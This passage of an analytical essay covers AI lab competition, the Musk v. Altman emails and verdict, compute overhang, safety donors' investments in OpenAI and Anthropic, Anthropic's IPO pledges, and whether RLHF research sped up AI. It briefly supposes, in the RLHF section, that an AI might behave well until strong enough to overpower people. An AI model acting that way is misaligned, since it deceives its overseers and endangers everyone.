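This is a fear of concentrated power more than of accidents. The two call for different remedies, because another strong laboratory helps prevent one company from controlling AI but adds to the hurry that could make developers lose control of what they build. Altman later judged OpenAI by its effect on concentration, writing in a February 2023 text to Musk that it had ensured that nobody, Google included, was on a path to "unilateral control over AGI" (reproduced from the court record in Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). Someone worried mainly about accidents could see the resulting competition as the problem, since it gives developers more reason to hurry.

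By the break-even calculation, the benefit of OpenAI's entry also depended on how dangerous it would have been for DeepMind to reach advanced AI first. DeepMind's founders worried about the same catastrophe and had tried to get Google to set up an ethics board. OpenAI's founders could reasonably distrust Google's control of DeepMind, but they couldn't count the full difference in risk between a careful laboratory and a reckless one as a benefit of entering.

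The two laboratories competed for staff from the day OpenAI was announced. Hours before the announcement, on 11 December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone on the team "massive counteroffers", and he proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. OpenAI raised its founding team's pay from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later Musk wanted to go higher, saying that otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

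OpenAI's name came from a plan to share its research widely, but the founders soon had doubts about that too. In January 2016 someone sent Musk an article by Alexander, which argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps whoever is least scrupulous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered that sharing everything was good for recruitment in the meantime, but that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

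### How computing power brought in investors

In February 2016 Sutskever thought that top people and their ideas mattered most and that large computer clusters played "a less important role", but within eighteen months he had reversed his view. OpenAI (2024) published the emails that record this change in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, while defending itself against Musk. OpenAI chose which emails to include, so they support its side of the dispute, but they also show how its leaders reasoned.

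Until about 2017, a big cluster mostly let a laboratory run many experiments at once, which wasn't a great advantage, so universities could still compete with Google. That changed when several groups worked out how to spread one experiment over hundreds of processors. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a competitive cluster now had to be 10 to 100 times larger. A single experiment for the system OpenAI was training to play the video game Dota 2 used more than a thousand processor cores.

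In July Sutskever proposed that OpenAI go from 600 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI) to 5,000 as soon as possible. Buying them would cost up to $12 million, and running them over the next year would cost another $5–6 million. Spending would then have to grow exponentially every year, although he thought the hardware for general AI might cost less than $10 billion in total. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports OpenAI's own account that, as a nonprofit, it raised less than $45 million from Musk and just over $90 million from other donors. Sutskever's upper figure for hardware was about seventy times the total raised.

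Sutskever wrote in his July email that to be "in the business of building safe AGI", OpenAI had to have the best AI results each year and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". This ruled out staying small and studying safety using whatever others published.

The rest followed quickly:

- On 13 July, according to notes by Greg Brockman, another founder, Musk said that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed.
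- On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman proposed a for-profit company from 2018 and, at some unspecified later date, a government project.
- On 11 August OpenAI's system beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota 2. Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step.
- In September they fell out over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the job of chief executive and initial control of the board, which he said would soon be diluted.

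Brockman and Sutskever refused. They told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and that his terms could make him the dictator. They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions and kept them from pressing him on control. Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit.

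Musk soon changed his mind about what OpenAI needed. In January 2018 he wrote that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and by OpenAI's account he proposed merging it into his car company, Tesla. Brockman replied that he wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit and to refuse to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He also wanted custom chips, a massive data center and 900 employees by the end of 2020, which was already hard to reconcile with those aims.

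Musk left OpenAI in February 2018. That December he said its chance of being relevant without a dramatic change was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investors' money and pay them a capped profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer. In a message published in Internal Tech Emails' *Musk v. Altman begins*, Altman later told Musk that he had seen "no alternative" given the capital required.

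Microsoft had its own competitive reasons for backing OpenAI. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "highly skeptical" of an imminent breakthrough, as Big Technology reported from the trial, but the company worried about losing OpenAI to Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI had entered the race to keep AI away from Google, and it now depended on Microsoft, which was partly trying to keep up with Amazon.

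### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by turning a project he had funded with $38 million into a business. He wanted them removed and more than $100 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and on 18 May the jury decided that he had sued too late. The jurors took about 90 minutes to decide, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

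The nine jurors' unanimous verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*. She said substantial evidence supported the finding.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so the cut-off dates for the harm were August 2021 and August 2022. The cut-off for his remaining claim, that Microsoft had helped, was November 2021. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before those dates, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk had testified that he understood the full change only in 2023, and that suspecting someone might steal your car isn't the same as having it stolen.

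The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Its core finding was that Musk had waited too long to sue, not that OpenAI had acted lawfully, according to the Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. OpenAI's lawyer nevertheless said the verdict confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk said he would appeal. An antitrust claim against OpenAI and Microsoft was still open after the verdict, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

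Even a ruling on the merits would have settled only a question of charity law. Knowing whether OpenAI kept its promises to its donors would not tell us whether it made the race safer or more dangerous.

### Whether OpenAI's entry sped up the race

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Anchorage Daily News article *Musk wanted control over OpenAI, emails released by the company allege* (2024) called the release "the starting gun" of the current arms race. A former climate activist, commenting on a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post by Akash, wrote that the AI safety community had created the race, "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside". But it is hard to establish what would have happened without that community, and the evidence is much better for some of the causal links than for others.

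Competition influenced when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company had been preparing a stronger model, GPT-4, for early 2023. In February 2023, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot based on an older model within about two weeks. Some of the executives feared that a rival would release one first. They also wanted user feedback to improve GPT-4, which is a safety reason as well as a commercial one.

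Two months earlier, Altman had similarly considered releasing a model partly to keep competitors out. On 1 October 2022, he told OpenAI's board by email that he wanted to release a model that people could run on their own computers, about as capable as the older GPT-3, before the start-up Stability or someone else did. He argued that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded. Willison (2026) quotes the email from the court exhibits. The email was about a different product, so it doesn't explain ChatGPT's timing. ChatGPT's success ended up encouraging competitors, since it showed investors how large the market might be.

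Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release, according to the New York Times. The newspaper reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI and had created a fast track for approvals. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February, and in April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. In the week ChatGPT went viral, Hassabis told his biographer: "This is war. They've parked the tanks in my front yard." TBPN Digest describes him as someone who dreams of retiring to a quiet research institute but is too competitive to quit.

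That is close to what critics of entry predict, including a rival lowering its standards for release. Google later recovered so well that OpenAI declared its own "code red", according to the headline of Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*.

Some new laboratories were clearly founded in reaction to older ones. OpenAI's founders wrote that they were responding to Google and DeepMind. In 2023 Musk presented xAI as an alternative to OpenAI and Google. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, several years after Anthropic's founders did, and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. A founder who trusts himself more than the existing careful laboratory has a reason to start another, and later founders can apply the same reasoning to his.

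Other newcomers merely came later. The Chinese company DeepSeek was founded in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, but the hedge fund behind it had been buying AI chips for years. The commenter on Akash's post cited a Chinese professor who had just called for an all-out effort to beat the United States. The commenter blamed ChatGPT for giving such people a proof of concept. ChatGPT may well have strengthened their case, but the Chinese plan that Musk forwarded in July 2017 was more than five years older.

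The best reply to the charge is that somebody would have scaled up AI anyway. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. By 2021 Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, that it withheld from general release, and in 2022 it trained a language model three times the size of GPT-3. Sutskever's own emails support this. He credited many groups with making large experiments possible, and noted that Google had just used a hundred times the usual computing power on one project while Facebook was training across 256 GPUs.

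This is strong evidence that powerful language models would exist even without OpenAI, but weaker evidence about when they would have arrived. Google's largest models came after GPT-3 had shown in 2020 what larger models could do, so some of them may have been responses to it. A model that Google keeps in its laboratory also doesn't attract the same investment as one that millions of people use. OpenAI very probably brought forward public chatbots, looser release standards at Google and a great deal of spending. Nobody has shown how much sooner this made the dangerous systems arrive, whether by months or several years.

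Defenders who rely on this reply also have to explain what OpenAI's entry achieved. If progress would have been about as fast without it, the benefit has to come from OpenAI's safety work, its influence on others or its check on Google's power. Sutskever expected more in 2017, when he thought that with enough money, OpenAI had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". A company with that much influence on how AI arrives would probably also influence when it arrives.

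### Building early, while chips are scarce

Altman has also argued that reaching general AI sooner can make it safer. His February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* distinguishes how soon general AI arrives from how fast it then improves. He thought an early arrival followed by slow improvement was safest, and that an early arrival made slow improvement more likely because there would be less of a "compute overhang".

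An overhang is a stock of computing power that AI developers could use but haven't yet. Suppose that a human-level system needs 10,000 chips to run. If someone invents it when the world has 100,000 suitable chips, at most ten copies can run at once until more chips are made. If someone invents it years later, when there are five million, 500 copies could run almost immediately. People would get little warning, and safety researchers would have little chance to learn from weaker systems. On this view, a voluntary delay could be dangerous because the supply of chips would keep growing during it.

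The argument works best if the supply of chips grows at the same rate whatever AI developers do. That was roughly true when video games drove the market. But successful AI products create demand for chips, and AI companies are now the main buyers of the most advanced ones. Building AI early therefore uses up one overhang but helps pay for the factories that could create the next. Better algorithms can also turn chips already in use into an overhang. If somebody finds a way to run the system on 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, the five million chips can run 5,000 copies instead of 500. The increase is larger if more chips have been built by then.

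Altman later sought far more chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that he was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to expand chip production. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. Critics see these efforts as proof that his argument about scarcity was insincere.

Altman has a partial defense. An overhang consists of unused capacity, so capabilities can still rise step by step if developers use every new chip immediately. But this defense gives up the advantage of building early, which was that scarce chips would limit how fast the first powerful systems could spread. It also permits any amount of expansion, as long as somebody uses the chips. OpenAI also wanted more hardware before Altman made his argument for building early. In a 2017 email calling for an overwhelming advantage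 in hardware, Sutskever predicted that within as little as four years each overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". This is the sudden arrival that Altman later wanted to avoid.

Alexander replied to Altman's essay in March 2023. He asked readers to imagine the oil company ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change, firmly promising to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be touched, but then wonder how anyone would recognize that moment, whether it had already passed, and why the company planned to keep drilling until then. He also described critics' complaint that faster progress leaves alignment researchers less time to work on the problem.

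The comparison isn't entirely fair to Altman, because researchers learn about AI safety from working with AI systems, while nobody learns to prevent climate change by burning oil. If early models are weak enough to be harmless and similar enough to later ones to be informative, getting them sooner could be worth some lost time. But OpenAI would need to slow down before the models stopped being harmless. Altman's essay acknowledged that "at some point" it might be important for the leading developers to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models, but it didn't say how they would know when that point had come.

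## Donors and investors who put money into AI companies for the sake of safety

OpenAI's nonprofit raised roughly $135 million in donations, including $30 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder that considered advanced AI one of the gravest dangers to humanity. Four years later, investors with the same worry provided much of Anthropic's first funding.

People who fear AI have financed the companies that build it for two reasons. Some hoped to influence how a company behaved. Others expected AI shares to become very valuable and planned to spend the profits on making AI safe.

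### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it announced that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. He and one other director would oversee the lab's safety and governance work.

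Open Philanthropy said it made the grant more for this partnership than for the work the money would fund. It thought OpenAI was fairly likely to become extremely important and to have far more influence over how AI turned out than groups that only studied the risks. It also disclosed that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

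The money probably mattered more to OpenAI than Open Philanthropy's reasoning suggests. One year's funding would have covered most of the cost of the chips Sutskever asked for in July 2017, two months before Musk threatened to stop donating. Open Philanthropy wanted influence, and it had some leverage because OpenAI needed donors, but its money also helped OpenAI keep up with Google.

Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021. During those years OpenAI turned to investors and began selling access to GPT-3. Little is public about how he voted. He may have strengthened OpenAI's safety work or talked the other directors out of worse decisions, but if he tried to keep OpenAI from becoming a commercial competitor at the frontier, he failed. Microsoft's first investment was more than thirty times the size of the grant, so OpenAI soon had much less reason to care what Open Philanthropy thought.

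Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife and brother-in-law had helped to found Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft. Within five days Altman was reinstated and Toner was leaving the board. She later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

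That episode came after the grant had ended, so we can't infer from it what Karnofsky could have done. But it shows that a board seat may carry little power. Directors can't vote on a release nobody has told them about, and even a majority of the board couldn't enforce its decision once the staff and the main investor opposed it.

### The early investors in Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led the round, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, joined in April 2022, when he led the next round. His companies put in about $500 million for non-voting shares.

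In an online discussion in 2025, Tallinn defended his policy, which is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He thinks Moskovitz does much the same. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, as they funded other companies founded by former OpenAI staff. He gives away more as he gets richer. He also thinks his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly, which is when AI shares should pay best, so the investment works as a kind of insurance.

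But if AI advances quickly, donors also have less time to spend the money, which weakens the insurance. A donor who becomes a billionaire two years before the dangerous systems arrive can't buy ten years' worth of research in that time, because new researchers need training and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on digital money and decision theory, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or its views on safety, or to take part personally in something he judged would increase the risk of human extinction. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

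Tallinn found one version of this criticism fair. Under functional decision theory, a proposed account of rational choice, people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. On that view, investors who all reason that "others would fund the company anyway" have no better excuse than the farmers on the lake.

Wei Dai answered that he didn't endorse this argument. He suspected that different people's choices are hardly linked in the way the theory requires, because people differ in risk tolerance, ethics and much else. He relied instead on ordinary game theory and common-sense morality.

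Even if the theory is right, its effect depends on how many investors reason like Tallinn. If all of them stayed away, many others who don't think AI is dangerous would still want the shares. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reproduces prospectus figures showing that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026. The 2021 round was less than a tenth of one percent of that. Safety-minded investors could perhaps have delayed Anthropic in 2021 by refusing together, but they couldn't cut off its funding now.

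### If someone else would have invested

Suppose a start-up wants $100 million and ordinary investors are ready to provide all of it. If a donor funds the whole round instead, the company's budget doesn't change, and he gets little influence because the founders can replace him if they don't like his conditions. If ordinary investors would have provided only $60 million, the donor has given the company an extra $40 million for researchers and chips, and the founders have a good reason to listen to him.

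Investments that give an investor more influence over an AI company also tend to do more harm by speeding up the race. An investor therefore can't easily claim that his money gave him a say in how the company ran but made no difference to the race.

A donor may instead invest for the returns and give them to safety research. If somebody else would have bought the shares, he hasn't sped up the company, but he has redirected profits that would have gone to an ordinary investor. The more replaceable his money is, the stronger the case for investing this way. Tallinn's argument that founders can always find funding is therefore a good defence of investing to donate, though it does little to justify investing for influence.

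Few investments are completely replaceable, however. Ordinary investors who lose their place in a funding round may put some of their money into another AI company. If a donor's $100 million displaces the same amount from other investors, and they put a quarter of it into rivals, the donor has added $25 million to the race even though the company he backed has no more money than it would have had without him.

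A donor's reputation is also harder to replace than his money. Tallinn thought it plausible, but wasn't sure, that having investors who cared about safety helped Anthropic with its early recruiting. A venture capitalist's $10 million would have bought the same chips without reassuring a safety researcher who was wondering whether to join. In the break-even calculation, such an endorsement could raise both a careful company's chance of winning and how much that company speeds up the race.

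Tallinn also believed that Anthropic's founders could have raised as much from others, perhaps on better terms, but didn't want venture capitalists' interest in profit to play a large part in their early strategy. If he is right, investors like him may have helped Anthropic mainly by leaving it alone when others might have pressed for a product. That benefit would have lasted only as long as their money could fund the company.

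Anthropic's later investors have little formal power. Google and Amazon hold shares without votes, according to thezvi. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how the company has insulated itself from investor pressure. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, and a separate trust elects most of the board. This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster growth, but it also leaves little power to those who invest hoping to slow the company down.

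### What became of $500 million

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, seven months after Bankman-Fried led the Anthropic round, and prosecutors later said that he had bought the shares with customers' money. FTX's administrators sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million in March 2024 and the rest for $452 million a few months later.

The $500 million had grown to about $1.34 billion in two years. The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers and other creditors, and none went to AI safety. Bankman-Fried had also started a charitable fund that promised money to safety researchers, among others. Its staff resigned when FTX collapsed, warning that the fund probably couldn't honour many of its grants.

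FTX's investment in Anthropic was a brilliant financial bet, and the administrators sold far too early. They held just under 8% of the company at the start of 2024. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Even if later share issues had halved FTX's percentage, the stake would have been worth nearly $60 billion.

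This case is extreme because it involved fraud, but other investors also have to sell their shares, or give them to someone who will, before safety researchers can use the money. When asked in 2025 about limits on his giving, Tallinn cited cryptocurrency prices and the difficulty of turning his holdings into cash. He had tied his minimum giving for 2024 to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. That minimum came to $42 million, and he reported $51 million in grants that year. He was therefore giving large sums, mostly for AI safety, well before Anthropic's shares traded publicly. His giving is evidence that he intends to spend his wealth as he says, but it can't all be counted as a return on his investment in Anthropic.

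Moskovitz's stake is harder to trace. He and Tuna moved it in 2025 to a nonprofit they haven't identified, so as not to profit personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, but that covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities that help the world's poorest people, to $1 billion, partly because it expected considerably more money for such work. That is an excellent use of money, but it doesn't make AI safer. It therefore can't make up for a donor's having made AI more dangerous, unless one is willing to trade lives saved now against a risk to everybody.

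### The pledges in Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus that American companies must file before they sell shares to the public. It set out promises of charitable giving that would far exceed anything the early investors have spent. Anthropic said roughly 20% of its shares would go to the "public good", as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The promises fall into three groups, with different people in charge of each.

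The table values them at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November. The employee figures are based on an estimate by the technology site TechCrunch.

| | Shares | Value | Position in November 2026 | Who decides its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $74 billion | Anthropic has moved the shares to a company it owns | Anthropic |
| Employees' pledges and Anthropic's match | About 790 million | $69 billion | Employees have pledged, but most can't yet transfer their shares | The employees who give |
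| Founders' pledges | About 1.35 billion | $118 billion | The founders can still change their minds | Each founder |

Together these come to nearly 18% of the company, close to Anthropic's round figure. The founders' part makes up almost half of that and is the least certain.

Anthropic announced its fund a week before the filing, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund starts with 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a fixed baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offering price of $83 a share, so the first addition could come when the share price reaches $124.50. The fund's shares carry no votes.

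Anthropic set up the fund as an ordinary company rather than a charity so that it could choose freely between different kinds of giving. It has promised more details about how it will govern the fund, but hasn't said when the fund will start paying out. So far, the contribution has only moved shares from Anthropic to a company it wholly owns. Anthropic has made a public commitment that would be embarrassing to back out of, but no outside organisation yet has the money or a right to it.

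It is also unclear how much of the money would go to safety. Anthropic said it does most of its mission-related work, including safety research, inside the company because that work also has commercial value. For the fund, it suggested large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people, and its main example was workers whom AI might harm. In a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, summarised by thezvi, Amodei nevertheless counted the 5% contribution among the costly things Anthropic had done for safety. The contribution may cost Anthropic's other shareholders money, but whether it improves safety depends on how the fund is spent.

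The fund can't use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. This keeps a company with tens of billions to spend from using that money to influence elections. It also keeps the largest pool of money from funding a campaign for binding limits on all developers, which Amodei himself thinks are necessary. Anthropic funds politics separately, and in 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

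The employees' money is more likely to reach safety researchers. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Anthropic has set aside more than 550 million shares for this. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested much of the money would go to AI safety and to groups associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

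Many of these employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, they may put the shares into donor-advised funds, a type of charitable giving account. The donor gives up the money and gets the tax deduction immediately, but the fund doesn't have to pass any of it on to a working charity in a given year. An employee could therefore fully keep a pledge while a safety organisation waited years for a grant.

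Anthropic's founders have each pledged 80% of their shares. Canelakes quotes the prospectus as calling the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled when they will give or to whom. They may have to hold their shares for up to a year after the offering. They could give most of them away without losing control, because a founder who keeps just 2% of the ordinary shares he or she held at the offering still has a say in how the founders vote their controlling share, as Sataua explained in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). Founders therefore don't need to delay giving to protect the company's mission.

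Pledging Anthropic stock to charity also gives employees some power over the company. According to thezvi, they receive special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged, and together with the founders they can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. Employees who have pledged the most may well use their votes more wisely than ordinary shareholders would, but their causes also benefit when the share price rises.

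### Whether AI money makes people too kind to AI companies

Wei Dai's fear of becoming biased applies to far more people now than in 2021. An Anthropic employee who pledges $1 million in shares under the three-for-one match can expect her favourite charities to receive $4 million. If a scandal halves the share price, the charities lose $2 million. She therefore has a reason to hope that the scandal stays out of the newspapers, even though she never meant to keep any of the money. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their personal profit by moving their shares to a nonprofit, but their causes could still lose money when Anthropic does badly. The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem because its wealth is largely a stake in the company it oversees.

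Between 19 and 23 November, a fall of about $7 in the share price cut the combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match by about $12 billion, more than Coefficient Giving had reported directing in twelve years.

Evidence that the bias has changed anyone's judgement is much weaker. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has accused people around Open Philanthropy of playing down their concerns to keep political influence. A safety researcher who knows Open Philanthropy's AI staff well replied that he had never felt such pressure from them. In the same reply, he called Amodei's views on the risk of an AI takeover indefensible. Karnofsky has said that if everyone thought as he did, AI development would probably pause. He is married to Anthropic's president and has worked at the company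 since 2025.

It is easier to say that AI is terrifying, as Anthropic itself does, than to say that a company your friends run should stop training its next model. If these ties do any damage, it would consist mostly of things people don't write and grants they don't apply for, which outsiders can hardly count. One Anthropic employee took the danger seriously enough to make a rule that he wouldn't treat his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay at the company or keep quiet about it. The rule is sensible, but nobody else can tell whether he is keeping it.

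The best reply is that a safety organisation that refuses all money from AI shares may have three researchers, hardly any computing power and no way to make anyone listen. Selling the shares early would make a donor more independent, but it can mean giving up a lot of money. FTX's administrators got $1.34 billion for a stake that might have fetched more than forty times as much in 2026. Even a small part of the difference, spent on good research, could have paid for more work than the whole field did for most of its history.

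How convincing this is depends on the work. If a researcher invents a better way to detect deception in a model, the method is useful whoever paid for it, and others can check whether it works. Some bias in the donor is acceptable for research like that. Bias matters more when someone has to judge whether Anthropic is safe enough to continue, because the donor's wealth depends on the answer and there may be no quick way to check it. Ten times the budget won't help much if the money makes an evaluator slower to conclude that the company isn't safe enough.

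Evaluation is also fairly cheap compared with the sums in the prospectus, so donors without AI shares could pay for much of it. METR says it hasn't accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to their models. Such an evaluator would still have to ask where its donors' money came from. If most large donors to AI safety eventually hold Anthropic stock, evaluators will find it harder to find large donors who don't, just as their judgements become more important.

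## When safety research makes AI more capable: human feedback and safety benchmarks

More money for safety research makes AI safer only if the research does more for safety than for capabilities. That can be hard to judge, as it is with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard example of capability spillover. Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed the method, and the company later used it to make ChatGPT.

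### From backflips to ChatGPT

It is hard to write a formula that scores a backflip, though most people can recognise a good one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others, described a way to train programs using people's judgements instead. People watched pairs of short clips of a program controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game, and picked the better clip. A second program learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became the score that the first program was trained to raise. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. Making 5,000 judgements took about five hours, or roughly $36 of work at the American minimum wage.

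Christiano didn't expect this to be enough for very advanced AI. People can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a system might behave until it was strong enough to overpower them. But he recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought human judgements were too expensive to train AI on, so they weren't interested in how the method might eventually fail. He hoped a simple working version would lead people to the harder problems.

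OpenAI's researchers then moved the method to language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, so somebody who typed in a question might get back a list of similar questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT, which follows instructions:

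1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learned to predict the rankings. This took 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning pushed the model towards answers that scored higher.

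The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. It treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. In the third step OpenAI also penalised the model for straying too far from the version that imitated people, because a model trained to raise its score will otherwise find answers that score higher than they deserve.

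The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was first given some examples of what to do. On tasks where the answer should have kept to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT was no better on tests of social bias. It did worse on some standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they removed much of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training.

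The contractors were judging answers to the sort of request OpenAI's customers made. GPT-3 had at least as much knowledge as the small model but was bad at using it to answer such requests. It hardly matters to a customer whether a model's answers improve because it has more knowledge or because it uses that knowledge better. The computing power needed to produce a word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so customers could get answers that people liked better with about a hundredth of the computing. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, using conversations.

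### Whether RLHF brought advanced AI closer

After ChatGPT set off a scramble at Google and a rush of investment, Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He argued that RLHF wasn't very important to AI companies' profits, because training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that somebody else would have done it if it had become important. He also argued that safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so they had probably contributed only a small part of its progress.

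He added that holding RLHF back would also have had drawbacks, because people would have kept underestimating what language models could do and then caught up quickly. This argument resembles Altman's about unused chips and has the same weakness, since an early surprise can bring in money that makes every later model bigger.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Apart from OpenAI, only Anthropic had its own RLHF system, and its staff had largely come from OpenAI, so he saw little sign that other laboratories had been about to build one.

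Christiano replied that people were excited because ChatGPT was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and because few had noticed how much the models had improved since GPT-3. He thought the public would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have made something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too and might have held back if someone had made a forceful case to him.

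Their estimates were closer than the argument suggests. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go to especially dangerous work and that ChatGPT might have made the race much worse. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would be four weeks or more.

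In a footnote he added later, Christiano made what he called a wild guess that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". The arithmetic is consistent, since a few tenths of a percent of four years is about that long. But the estimate covers only one person's contribution.

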